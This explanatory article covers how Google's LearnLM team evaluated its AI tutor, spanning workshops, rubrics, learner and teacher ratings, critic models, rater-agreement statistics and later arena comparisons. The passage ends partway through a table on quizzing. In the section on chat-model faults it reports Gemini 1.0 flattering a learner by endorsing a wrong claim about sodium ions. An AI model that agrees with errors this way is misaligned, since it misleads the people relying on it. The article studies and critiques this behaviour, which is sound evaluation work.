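# How Irina Jurenka's LearnLM team evaluated AI tutors with learners and educators

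## What the team wanted to measure and what it compared

LearnLM-Tutor is an experimental AI tutor that teaches students through text chat. Google built it by further training Gemini 1.0, its general-purpose language model at the time, on example teaching conversations. The work was part of LearnLM, a project with staff from Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), Google Research, YouTube and several other parts of the company. In May 2024, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues published *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, which describes the tutor and seven ways of judging how well it taught. They emphasized evaluation, writing that a shared way of evaluating tutors would "likely enable progress more than any single product".

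Irina Jurenka, the research lead, came to education from AI research. She studied psychology at Westminster University and earned a doctorate at Oxford's centre for computational neuroscience, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Irina Jurenka*, and later worked on reasoning in language models. She told Michael Horn, in *DeepMind’s Learnings in Developing an AI Tutor*, that she was maybe "a beginner learning scientist", and that teachers and learning scientists worked with her team. She described her job as finding the fundamental scientific problems where language models meet education and looking for tractable solutions. Measurement is one such problem because developers improve a model by changing it, scoring it and keeping the changes that raise the score, and nobody had a reliable score for teaching.

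The team revised parts of the report on 28 November 2025, after criticism from the education researchers Jeremy Roschelle, Elizabeth McLaughlin and Kenneth Koedinger. The revisions include a new account of what learning science has established.

### Why a helpful model can teach badly

Companies train chat models to be helpful, which in practice means answering a request as fully as possible in one reply. This often doesn't help students learn. A student who pastes in a homework problem gets the solution but misses the practice, and may still feel that they have mastered the material. Jurenka, Kunesch and their colleague Muktha Ananda discussed this problem with large language models (LLMs) in *How & why did Google build an education specific LLM?*, an episode of the podcast Ed-Technical. The hosts wrote in the episode notes that the models are "designed to be helpful assistants, not teachers".

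The most obvious fault of chat models as tutors is that they give away answers. They also tend to agree with the user, which is a serious defect in a tutor. In one of the team's tests, a learner wrote that dissolving salt in water produces a negatively charged sodium ion. The ion is positive, but Gemini 1.0 replied that the learner seemed to have a good understanding of the basics. Chat models also write long replies because they try to finish the job in one message and include everything relevant, which gives a struggling reader too much text. Human tutors ask more questions in a session than their students do, whereas chat models rarely ask any. Students are also less polite to a machine than to a human teacher, and feel free to demand the answer or leave.

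A developer can try to correct all this with a prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation. When Jurenka and colleagues tried this, prompting worked for simple requests, such as asking for the student's grade level and choosing vocabulary to match, but gave unreliable results for most of what teachers do. They thought this was because a prompt has to state what to do, when to do it and what the exceptions are, and much of a good teacher's skill is hard to write down that way. So they turned to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. But in its follow-up report, *LearnLM* (December 2024), the team judged fine-tuning for each application impractical and expected developers to go on specifying behaviour by prompt.

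### Why teaching has no answer key

In Google DeepMind's *AI in the Classroom with Irina Jurenka* (2024), Jurenka and the mathematician Hannah Fry discussed what "good" teaching looks like. According to the revised report, learning science has produced some stable findings. The team cites a synthesis of nine earlier reviews that identified thirty overlapping principles of effective instruction. But many of the underlying experiments used small groups of similar people, mostly in rich Western countries, and tested one subject at one level. Applying each principle also requires choices, such as how long to wait between practice sessions or how many worked examples to give per question. The best combination of these choices often depends on the learner and the material.

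The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the 2024 text before its revision, called its view of learning science "dated and psychology-heavy" and seemingly limited to work on intelligent tutoring systems. This matters for the measurements because a rubric can only measure the kinds of teaching its designers thought to include.

Researchers who built AI tutors had mostly avoided the difficulty by borrowing scores from other fields. BLEU, for example, comes from machine translation. It counts how many short runs of words a generated text shares with a reference text written by a person, on the assumption that good translations resemble each other. That assumption fails for tutoring. One of the team's test items has a learner who must make the smallest even number from the digits 1, 7, 1 and 6, and who answers 1167. (The correct answer is 1176.) A tutor might reasonably ask which digits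 an even number can end in, or ask the learner to try dividing 1167 by two, and these two replies share almost no wording. "1167 is even" and "1167 is not even" differ by one word, but only the second would help. Scores of this kind are also easy to inflate. Jurenka and colleagues cite findings that a system which always answers "Hello" can score well, and that putting "teacher:" in front of a reply can raise its score.

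The alternative was human judgement, but earlier studies had made limited use of it, often relying on fewer than ten experts or on their own authors as raters. In the most common protocol, raters judged which of two replies sounded more like a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student and which helped more. These questions are sensible but leave out much of what teachers do.

### From workshops to a rating question

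The team began by asking people what they wanted from a tutor. It held two workshops in the UK, one with 60 learners, primarily university students, and one with 34 educators, mainly high school teachers of science and mathematics. Groups of five to eight discussed their own experience, then imagined how AI might help a struggling learner or make things worse. Two researchers independently coded the participants' notes, then merged their themes. Learners described overload, poor time management and material that felt irrelevant, and many found it easier to ask a machine for clarification because they were less afraid of being judged. Educators were more sceptical, and worried about false statements, cheating, long replies pitched at the wrong level and students becoming dependent. The team acknowledges that it chose participants for practical convenience, and students in poorer countries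 or teachers of younger children might have set other priorities.

In one smaller study, three adults took an online Python course while researchers, posing as an AI tutor, answered their questions by chat. The learners wanted short messages and small steps, and they did not want the tutor to give away too much, because they took pride in working things out. The first advice from six teachers and academics, given in interviews, was not to provide solutions too early. Another group at Google built a programming assistant with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches at New York University, and arrived at much the same first rule.

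From these sessions and a review of the literature the team chose five principles:

- **Active learning:** the learner works with the material through discussion, practice and creation, and does not merely take it in.
- **Cognitive load:** the tutor structures information, divides it into manageable pieces and presents it in more than one medium.
- **Metacognition:** the learner thinks about their own thinking, and so can carry a skill into new contexts.
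- **Curiosity:** the tutor motivates the learner and stimulates interest.
- **Adaptation:** the tutor works out where the learner stands and what they want, and plans a way between the two.

Google has kept a five-part scheme for evaluating later models. A Google Cloud page on LearnLM reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its competitors on each of five learning science principles.

Raters can't score "active learning" directly, so teachers helped the team turn each principle into behaviour that someone could look for in a transcript. For single messages, the rater first decides whether the tutor should keep the student actively participating at that point, for instance with a question or a practice problem, and if so, whether the message does this. For whole conversations, the rater marks agreement on a five-point scale with statements such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly".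 A language model acting as judge gets a yes-or-no question about whether the tutor promotes active engagement. The team varied the wording partly for convenience and partly to see whether different ways of assessing the same principle gave the same verdict.

The principle concerns what the learner does with the material, but all three questions concern what the tutor writes. A tutor that ends every message with a question can earn full marks even if the student answers "ok" each time. The conversation rubric partly guards against this with a statement that the tutor does not ask so many questions that it withholds information unproductively, but this statement also describes the tutor. The cognitive load principle lost one part entirely, because a tutor that works only in text cannot present anything in a second medium.

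### Seven measures and their costs

Jurenka and colleagues set out the decisions that any such evaluation involves and then picked seven combinations, so that each option appeared somewhere.

| Measure | Source of the conversations | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Learner feedback | Paid learners talk freely with a tutor about a video | The same learners, through seven questions |
| Turn-level ratings | The same free conversations | Educators, one tutor message at a time |
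| Conversation-level ratings | Subject experts play a learner in a set scenario | Educators, one whole conversation at a time |
| Side-by-side comparison | Pairs of those role-played conversations | Educators, who choose the better tutor |
| Language model evaluations | Prepared learner messages, each with a fresh tutor reply | A critic model |
| Pedagogy scores | Transcripts of human tutors at work | The probability that the tested model gives to the human tutor's words |
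| Arizona State interviews | Students on a programming course use the tutor | The students, in interviews |

The report also contains narrower tests of quizzing and of feedback on homework, which the team counts separately.

Real students give the most believable evidence, but they are hard to recruit, they use the tutor as they please, and it is hard to justify giving them one that may be poor. Paid participants are always available and can consent to testing a weak tutor, but they lack a student's reason for using it. If they can talk freely, they may find something they want to learn, though their sessions may be short and lazy. Giving them a scenario guarantees that the sessions cover the intended situations, and makes them act out someone else's motives. Expertise involves a similar tradeoff. A physicist playing a beginner will catch a false statement about waves but may never ask a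 beginner's naive questions, while a real beginner will ask them and then believe a wrong answer.

Judging a single message is quick and demands less of the rater, but some faults, like repeating an explanation that has already failed, show only across several messages. Judging whole conversations requires expert raters and more of their attention. Automatic scoring is fast and cheap but sometimes wrong. When raters compare two tutors side by side, they don't have to agree on what a "4" means, but the comparison takes longer and the order of presentation can sway them.

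The choice between learners and educators as judges most directly affects what ratings can show. Learners are the users, but the team notes that they cannot always judge teaching or accuracy. It cites Louis Deslauriers and colleagues' *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), in which students in active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. Educators do not have this problem, but they have to infer learning from a transcript.

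Most of the seven evaluations differ from one another in several ways. If paid learners liked a tutor and educators reading role-played conversations did not, the disagreement could be due to the judge, the scenario or the speaker's expertise. Learner feedback and turn-level ratings are the easiest to compare because they draw on the same conversations. The team leaves a systematic study of the separate choices to future work.

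None of the seven measures a learning outcome. Jurenka and colleagues call the effect on real students' learning "an important test" of any AI tutor and observe that very few studies have measured it, but theirs did not either. This omission is more noticeable because her team's aim, according to the OECD speaker page *Irina Jurenka*, is AI that "improves learning outcomes for everyone".

### What stood on each side of the comparison

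The team built five versions of its tutor, M0 to M4, and LearnLM-Tutor is M4. The team trained the earliest, M0, on text chats between paid human tutors and learners. These chats were disappointing because people sent messages out of order, talked about their payment and varied in skill. M1 was the last version trained on them.

Two kinds of synthetic conversation replaced it. In the first, one language model played the learner and another the tutor. The tutor model was notified when the learner model was about to make a mistake, so that it could show how to respond. The second consisted of dialogues made from step-by-step solutions in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. The team and a group of teachers also wrote a small number of "golden conversations" that showed every behaviour the model was meant to learn. M2 was trained on a tenth of these conversations and M3 on all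 of them, and M4's training gave them extra weight. The hand-written examples mostly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the synthetic ones taught skills such as finding and correcting mistakes.

M0 to M3 used PaLM 2.0, an older Google model, as their base, and M4 used Gemini 1.0. M3 far outperformed plain PaLM 2.0 on many of the team's measures. The team describes M4 as basically M3 on a new base, but M4's lead over prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller, largely because Gemini 1.0 was a better general model than PaLM 2.0.

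For the main comparison the team ran both tutors inside the same software, which fed each model a system prompt, the lesson material and the conversation so far. The system prompts differed. Gemini 1.0 received a public tutoring prompt by Ethan and Lilach Mollick, which tells the model to introduce itself, ask one question at a time and find out the student's level and prior knowledge. LearnLM-Tutor received a private prompt that the team had designed to work with its training data. (One sentence in the appendix attaches the Mollick prompt to LearnLM-Tutor instead. It contradicts the rest of the report and looks like a slip.)

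So the test compares two packages of model and prompt. To separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt, the team would ideally test each model with each prompt, but it reports only two of the four combinations. It explains that the private prompt could not be used directly with the base model, which accounts for one missing combination but not the other, LearnLM-Tutor with the Mollick prompt. Jurenka and colleagues write that their results suggest fine-tuning adds capabilities beyond strong prompting, but the prompt may partly explain the difference they credit to training. Still, an outside prompt with a good reputation is harder to dismiss as deliberately weak than one the team wrote itself, and a school choosing a product would be choosing a model and prompt together anyway.

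The team also says that LearnLM-Tutor had a serious disadvantage. Gemini 1.0 had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer, while LearnLM-Tutor had no such stage for teaching. The disadvantage looks smaller in light of the tutor's model card, a summary sheet in the appendix. According to the card, LearnLM-Tutor started from a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro that had already completed both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and was then trained further on teaching examples. That extra training may have removed some of what raters like in a chat model, so the disadvantage could still be real.

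Another feature of the design favours LearnLM-Tutor. The principles behind the rating questions also shaped the golden conversations, and the team guided development from M0 to M4 mainly by the model's automatic scores on those principles. Gemini 1.0 had only the Mollicks' instructions, which were written for a different purpose. A higher rating for LearnLM-Tutor is therefore good evidence that the model learned the behaviours its makers wanted, but the ratings don't test whether those behaviours are the right ones for a student.

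## How learners and teachers rated the tutors

### What learners reported after 45 minutes

The team recruited learners on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each learner chose one of ten educational videos, on subjects from mathematics to public speaking, then spent 45 minutes with a tutor trying to master the material. Learners were paid £15 an hour and could earn a £5 bonus for finishing. Afterwards they answered seven questions: how much they felt they had learned, how confident they were of solving similar problems alone, how often the tutor seemed correct, how friendly it was, how well it helped them find mistakes, how well it avoided giving away answers, and how good it was overall.

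LearnLM-Tutor had the higher average on most questions, but only one difference was statistically significant. Its 27 learners felt more confident than the 33 who used prompted Gemini 1.0 that they could apply the material by themselves. A result counts as significant here if two equally good tutors would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. With seven questions tested at that threshold, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 30 percent if the answers were unrelated. The team therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, and the confidence result was still significant. The correction requires the smallest of the seven probabilities to fall below 0.05/7 (about 0.007), the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on.

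The other six results don't show that the tutors were equal. With groups of 33 and 27, a true difference in average scores of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only about half the time, even without the correction.

The team also discarded 77 of the 179 conversations it collected, leaving 102. Teachers had flagged 60 of the discarded conversations as poor, and the other 17 had fewer than ten turns. Some filtering was necessary because paid participants do produce junk, but the length filter would also remove short conversations in which a learner gave up on a tiresome tutor. The mix of subjects also differed between the tutors because learners picked their own videos. Mathematics was the subject of 22 of LearnLM-Tutor's 49 remaining conversations and 15 of Gemini's 53.

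A bigger problem is that all seven answers are impressions, which can mislead. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared students' impressions of their learning with their test scores. They randomly split 149 physics students at Harvard between two rooms for two class meetings. In one room, small groups attempted each problem before the instructor showed the solution. In the other, the instructor worked through the same problems on the same handouts while the students listened and filled in the answers. The rooms swapped methods for the second meeting. After each class, the students rated how much they had learned, then took a twelve-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the course materials. Students who attempted the problems first scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning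 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues concluded that students had mistaken the effort of working things out for a sign of poor learning.

Other studies have had mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in active classrooms felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture-based ones. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more in active sessions, perhaps because more advanced students judge their own learning better.

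Google trained LearnLM-Tutor to make learners work, so the Harvard bias would have lowered the tutor's scores if it operated here. The tutor instead scored higher on learners' confidence, which counts slightly in its favour. But the learners took no test, so their confidence may have been misplaced.

### Teachers judging one message at a time

Teachers then read the same conversations message by message and rated the tutor on nine teaching moves. They rated a move only where they thought the tutor should make it, so a tutor didn't lose marks for failing to correct a student who had made no mistake. The team counted a message only if at least three teachers had rated it, and used the majority rating.

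LearnLM-Tutor was significantly better at one of the nine moves, promoting engagement. The other differences could be due to chance. It seemed better at pointing out mistakes but worse at pointing out successes and speaking encouragingly. The team suspected that training the model not to flatter students had also removed some deserved praise. Another possible reason is that LearnLM-Tutor wrote shorter messages, averaging 298 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with Gemini's 423.

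These verdicts are worth little if the teachers did not agree with each other. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is how often two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings would differ. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. Across all nine moves, alpha was 0.359 for LearnLM-Tutor, so teachers disagreed about 64 percent as often as they would by chance. For Gemini 1.0 it was 0.325, or about 68 percent as often.

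| Teaching move | Alpha, LearnLM-Tutor | Alpha, Gemini 1.0 | Messages counted (LearnLM-Tutor / Gemini 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes engagement | 0.663 | 0.554 | 331 / 259 |
| Explains concepts | 0.657 | 0.655 | 274 / 369 |
| Identifies successes | 0.434 | 0.467 | 104 / 76 |
| Guides student | 0.319 | 0.318 | 175 / 191 |
| Speaks encouragingly | 0.300 | 0.244 | 229 / 203 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.278 | 0.231 | 24 / 16 |
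| Inspires interest | 0.066 | −0.006 | 201 / 216 |
| Identifies goal | 0.031 | −0.009 | 218 / 231 |
| Monitors motivation | 0.023 | −0.038 | 159 / 157 |

Teachers mostly agreed on whether a tutor had explained a concept or kept the student active, both of which are easy to see in a transcript. They agreed only about as often as expected by chance on whether it had monitored the student's motivation. So the one significant difference concerns a move that teachers recognised fairly consistently, while the motivation ratings provide almost no evidence about the tutors.

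An alpha near zero can mean that teachers had different ideas of what monitoring motivation looks like, or that nearly all of them gave the same answer. If 95 percent of ratings are "yes", two random ratings differ only 9.5 percent of the time, so raters who disagree even that rarely get an alpha of 0. For this reason, *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a later study of AI tutoring, reports the share of high ratings alongside alpha.

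*SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for describing evaluations of human-AI systems, classes the overall figure as low reliability. Jurenka and colleagues argue that Krippendorff set no universal threshold, and that people marking chatbot replies for harm in an earlier study reached 0.37. Agreement is often weak in research on AI tutors. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), two university students scored tutor messages on a rubric, and their scores correlated at only 0.15. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.77 for the average of six experienced tutors' ratings. For a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.81 ÷ (6 − 5 × 0.81), or about 0.42, in the first case and about 0.36 in the second, which is close to the LearnLM-Tutor figure. By the same formula, combining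 three of Google's raters gives a reliability of roughly 0.6.

The team's statistical test treated every message as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. LearnLM-Tutor's 331 messages rated for promoting engagement came from at most 44 conversations, and messages in the same conversation share a learner and a topic. If ratings within a conversation correlated at 0.2 (an assumed value), the 331 messages would carry about as much information as 144 independent ones. For identifying mistakes, the counts were only 24 and 16, so the free conversations barely tested a skill that the team had specifically trained.

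The team also checked facts in the free conversations. Some participants filtered out nonsense and toxic messages, others picked out claims that a web search could verify, and subject experts then searched for each claim and recorded their sources. The experts fully verified 93 percent of LearnLM-Tutor's factual messages (213 of 229) and 96 percent of Gemini 1.0's (320 of 335). The difference was not significant (p = 0.13), which the team took as a sign that its training had not harmed accuracy. This is reassuring but not proof, because the counts are also compatible with LearnLM-Tutor being several percentage points less accurate than Gemini.

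### Whole conversations and direct comparisons

For the conversation-level ratings, people with graduate-level knowledge of a subject played the learner. Each followed a scenario that set the learner's personality, a goal (such as understanding how sound can be a wave), an opening message and a minimum number of messages. They acted out the scenario twice, once with each tutor, which removed much of the variation between learners and topics that had complicated the free sessions.

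Teachers rated each conversation on 27 statements. LearnLM-Tutor had the higher average on every teaching statement except the one about not contradicting itself. The difference was significant for two statements, one about making the student think by asking questions and one about giving the student chances to engage. Both concern active learning, so these ratings, which come from separate conversations with different learners, support the message-level finding.

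Jurenka and colleagues also highlighted "large effect sizes" on statements that missed significance, including those about stimulating interest and using analogies. "Large" is probably too generous. Most statements had more than 100 ratings, and with that many pairs an observed difference of a third of a standard deviation would normally be significant even on the corrected test. The non-significant differences must therefore have been modest, except perhaps for statements that seldom applied, such as adapting to a frustrated student (38 ratings).

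The teachers then compared the two conversations directly. Over 189 comparisons, they significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions: which tutor behaved better (leaving accuracy aside), which was most like an excellent human tutor, which understood the student better and which helped more. They had no preference on accuracy. This is the broadest result in LearnLM-Tutor's favour, but the order of the tasks may have contributed to it. The teachers had just marked both conversations on the 27 statements, most of which came from the team's own principles. Answering four items on active learning, for example, may have led them to give it extra weight when choosing the better tutor.

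Users of early versions complained that the tutor's needless questions slowed them down and frustrated them, so the team steered the model towards answering sooner. Between M2 and M4, the model's ratings fell on "does not give away answers too quickly" and rose on not withholding information unproductively. Both behaviours raise a tutor's rubric scores, but the scores don't show which balance between them helps students learn more.

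### Teachers saw more progress than learners did

The team also compared ratings of free conversations with all five versions of the tutor, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers: pedagogy | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Experts: accuracy | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Learners: tutor seemed correct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
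| Learners: confident of applying it alone | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Learners: tutor good overall | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The teachers' pedagogy score rose from 0.57 to 0.94, and nearly all of the gain came with M2, the first version trained without the human tutoring chats. Learners' overall rating rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, and they preferred M3 to M4.

Learners were particularly poor at judging accuracy. Expert-rated accuracy rose by 19 points from M0 to M4, but learners rated M4 correct about as often as M0. They trusted M3 least, though it was more accurate than the three versions before it. They did notice some changes, since their confidence in applying the material rose almost as much as the teachers' score. The learner samples were small, so a drop like M3's could be partly noise. Teachers scored the tutors on the same principles that guided the training,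 so their scores were likely to rise if the training worked at all.

### Putting the teaching instructions into the test

In December 2024 the team switched to a new model, LearnLM, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to follow whatever teaching instructions a school or developer supplied. The team also changed the test, writing 49 scenarios, each with its own instructions. In one, a programming student pastes in code that miscounts letters and wants a quick fix, while the instructions tell the tutor to be brief and not to hand over the code. All the models received the same instructions, which removed the difference in prompts that had complicated the May comparison. But the ratings now partly measured how well the tutors followed instructions, because one question asked which tutor had done this better.

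Educators role-played learners in 2,360 conversations, which a separate group of educators and teaching experts assessed. According to *LearnLM*, the assessors preferred the new model by 31 percent over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11 percent over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 percent over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not win rates. If 100 percent means choosing "much better" every time, 31 percent is about one step from the midpoint, or "slightly better", and 11 percent is a third of a step.

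The team also improved the analysis by using hierarchical regression, which estimates how generous each rater is and how each scenario affects scores, so that many ratings from one lenient person aren't treated as independent evidence. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative of the three because LearnLM was built on that model, so the gap between them reflects the added teaching data.

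The role-players were less impressed than the assessors. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either of the other models. Some found it patronising, and one complained that it was too reluctant to give answers "when it was clear the student needed it". A smaller trial in medical education had similar results. Nine physician educators mildly favoured LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro on all five questions (6.1 percent for better tutoring), while the 18 medical students who had talked to the models had no decisive preference.

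### The arena for learning

By May 2025 Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), a LearnLM team study led by Kevin McKee, then compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four rival models. The title refers to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two models. Chatbot Arena sends both models the same message at every turn, which doesn't suit tutoring because what a student says next depends on the tutor's reply. So in the learning arena, 189 educators role-played each scenario in two separate conversations, without knowing which models they were using. Another 206 educators and experts judged the resulting 1,333 match-ups, with about three people judging each one.

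The arena used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the judges' choices into a ranking. This method gives each AI model a strength *s*, chosen to best fit all the results, and assumes that A beats B with probability *s*<sub>A</sub> ÷ (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for tutoring. Excluding ties, it won 61.0 percent of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o (the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app), 71.3 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2 percent with OpenAI's o3 and 81.8 percent with an older release of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

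Google ran the contest, wrote the scenarios and had trained its own model, Gemini, for this kind of task. Identical instructions and blind judging limit the advantage this gave Gemini but don't remove it. The chat interface also had no special support for LaTeX, a notation for mathematical formulas, which could have put any model that relied on it at a disadvantage.

The role-players and reviewers disagreed again. The role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. The reviewers, answering nearly the same question about the same conversations, preferred Gemini. Both groups consisted of educators and teaching experts, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the split. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a bad tutor. *Evaluating Gemini in an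 Arena for Learning* cites the Harvard physics experiment and attributes the split to a tension between what students find immediately helpful and what is good teaching. This is plausible, but it assumes that the reviewers were right. Someone reading a transcript might undervalue a clear, direct explanation that the person in the conversation needed. The Harvard researchers had test scores to show that their students' impressions were wrong, but the arena did not collect any.

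## How language models scored the tutors

Teachers' ratings were too slow and expensive to guide day-to-day development, so between versions of the tutor, Jurenka and colleagues relied on critic models, which are language models prompted to score a tutor's reply against a stated criterion. At the end of each training phase, they used human ratings to check that higher critic scores reflected better teaching.

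### One critic for each behaviour

With help from teaching experts, the team turned its five principles into narrow tasks, such as pointing out a learner's mistake. For each task it wrote a set of learner messages that called for the behaviour. Scoring then had four steps:

1. The tutor receives a learner message, along with a lesson transcript or the start of a conversation if the task needs one.
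2. It writes three separate replies, because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next.
3. The critic, Google's PaLM 2.0, receives each reply with instructions for the task, often with examples of good and bad replies. For some tasks it also gets the correct answer or a description of the learner's mistake.
4. The critic gives a verdict, usually yes or no, and the team averages the verdicts.

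The team relied on prompts to make models judge teaching, although it had found them an unreliable way to make a model teach well. Judging is a narrower task, because a critic checks for one thing while a tutor has to work out what a student needs and then provide it. For example, the instructions for the misconceptions critic state that every learner message contains a mistake, so the critic only has to check whether the tutor pointed it out. The people who wrote the messages had already decided what a good tutor should do. A critic can also be a bigger, slower model than a tutor because no student is waiting for it. However, the team kept PaLM 2.0 as the critic, though it was older than the Gemini 1.0 models it was judging, so that scores stayed comparable across versions.

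| Task | What earns a pass | Learner messages | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on topic | Treating the learner's message as off-topic | 99 | ±10 points |
| Don't reveal the answer | Neither giving the full answer nor confirming the learner's | 32 | ±17 |
| Guide towards the answer | A useful hint or step that leaves the solution unsaid | 17 | ±24 |
| Promote active engagement | A question, a practice problem or something to try | 26 | ±19 |
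| Address misconceptions | Pointing out the learner's mistake | 20 | ±22 |
| Respond to stated feelings | A considerate response, such as suggesting a break | 13 | ±27 |
| Positive tone | A highly positive, enthusiastic reply | 20 | ±22 |
| Adapt to the learner's level | Meeting all of five criteria | 18 | ±23 |

LearnLM-Tutor scored higher on average than prompted Gemini 1.0 on promoting engagement, pointing out misconceptions, guiding learners towards an answer and staying on topic. In one test, a learner who knew the basics of the money supply wanted to go beyond AP economics, an advanced high school course. LearnLM-Tutor asked for the formula of the equation of exchange and scored 1. Gemini 1.0 asked whether the learner knew that the central bank controls the money supply, and scored 0.

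For these tests, the team removed the lines in Gemini's prompt that had it introduce itself and ask about the learner's level and prior knowledge, since Gemini would otherwise have answered every test message with those questions. This was sensible for most tasks, but it may have made Gemini worse at adapting to the learner's level.

### How two critics would judge the same reply

In an example from the published prompts, a learner asks whether they are right that 91 isn't prime because it equals 7 × 13. The tutor says that this is exactly right and asks whether 101 is prime. The engagement critic's instructions give this reply as an example of a pass because the tutor sets a new problem. The same reply would fail the "don't reveal the answer" critic, under whose instructions "even confirming that the student is correct counts as giving away the answer". But the learner had already given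 the answer and the reason for it, so the tutor had nothing left to reveal. To satisfy both critics, the tutor would have to move on without confirming a correct answer.

The team ran each critic on its own set of messages, so this exact clash may rarely have affected a score. But they used the critics' scores to guide development. Teachers wanted tutors to acknowledge correct work, and a rule that penalises confirmation could have contributed to LearnLM-Tutor's apparent weakness at pointing out successes.

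The tasks also overlap. The critic for adapting to the learner's level fails any reply that breaks one of its five criteria, which include not giving answers and checking the student's understanding. In one of its examples, a learner doesn't know what angular velocity is. The failing reply correctly defines the term in two sentences, and the passing one compares it to a spinning record, then asks whether the learner knows about radians. An average over all eight tasks therefore counts question-asking several times, and that was what LearnLM-Tutor did best.

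### Whether critic scores predict teachers' ratings

Jurenka and colleagues report a "surprisingly strong correlation" between average critic scores and teachers' ratings of single messages. However, they compared only a handful of versions of the tutor, and almost any measure that rose from one version to the next would correlate strongly with the teachers' ratings. Even the version numbers, 0 to 4, correlate with the teachers' average scores at 0.91.

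The comparison still has some value because teachers' ratings rose along with the critics' scores, and developers who optimise a score often raise it without improving what they care about. But most of the rise came with M2, when the team stopped training on its low-quality human tutoring chats, and even a crude measure would probably have detected that improvement. A stricter test would check whether the critics' scores match teachers' ratings of individual replies from the same version.

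The small sets of messages are another weakness. The margins in the table come from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 17 messages and a score of 50 percent, the margin is about 24 percentage points either way. Sampling three replies per message helps a little. The margin would fall to 14 points if the replies were independent, but replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together. A developer choosing between two similar versions could easily have mistaken noise for a real difference on any one task, though averaging over all eight tasks would reduce the noise.

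### How likely a model finds a human tutor's words

The team's other automatic measure needs no critic. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so it can also calculate how probable it finds a text that someone else wrote. Jurenka and colleagues reasoned that a model with a better grasp of teaching should find the messages of real tutors more probable. For a tutor message of *n* tokens, they calculated:

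*ℓ* = (log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) ÷ *n*

score = (*ℓ* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gives to the first token, *p*<sub>2</sub> to the second, and so on, given the conversation up to that point. Dividing by *n* keeps long messages from scoring badly just because they are long. *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *ℓ* for messages in ordinary conversations, and the team used them to remove the effect of general fluency. A score of 2 means that the tutor's message has an *ℓ* two standard deviations above the mean for ordinary conversations. In one transcript, a human tutor advised a learner to keep notes in hand during a presentation. This message scored 3.45 under LearnLM-Tutor, 1.52 under prompted Gemini 1.0 and −0.05 under M3.

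The 3,089 tutoring messages came from 100 transcripts of paid human tutors. The ordinary messages came from only nine short dialogues about things like ordering lunch, taken from websites for people learning English. LearnLM-Tutor scored significantly higher than prompted Gemini 1.0 (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), which the team took to mean that it understood human teaching better.

The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gap may have other causes. The team had trained LearnLM-Tutor to steer conversations back to the lesson, which could have made small talk about lunch less probable under that model. This would lower *μ* and raise the score even if the tutors' words were no more probable than before. Each model also ran with its own system prompt, which could account for part of the gap.

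The team had already judged these same transcripts too noisy for training. It argued that the noise should affect all models equally, so the comparison was still fair. Even so, a model that finds mediocre tutoring probable isn't necessarily a good tutor. The team had trained M0 on this data, and teachers gave M0 the lowest rating of all five versions. (M0 and M1 had to be left out of this test because they had already seen the transcripts.)

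### Quizzes and homework

Two narrower tests covered skills that matter in everyday study. In the first, the tutors responded to requests such as "Quiz me about X". Automatic measures checked whether each tutor kept to the cycle of question, answer and feedback and assessed answers correctly. People without teaching expertise then held a quiz conversation with each tutor, and teaching experts compared the results.

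| Quizzing measure | Gemini 1.0 | LearnLM-Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the quiz cycle | 52% | 80% |
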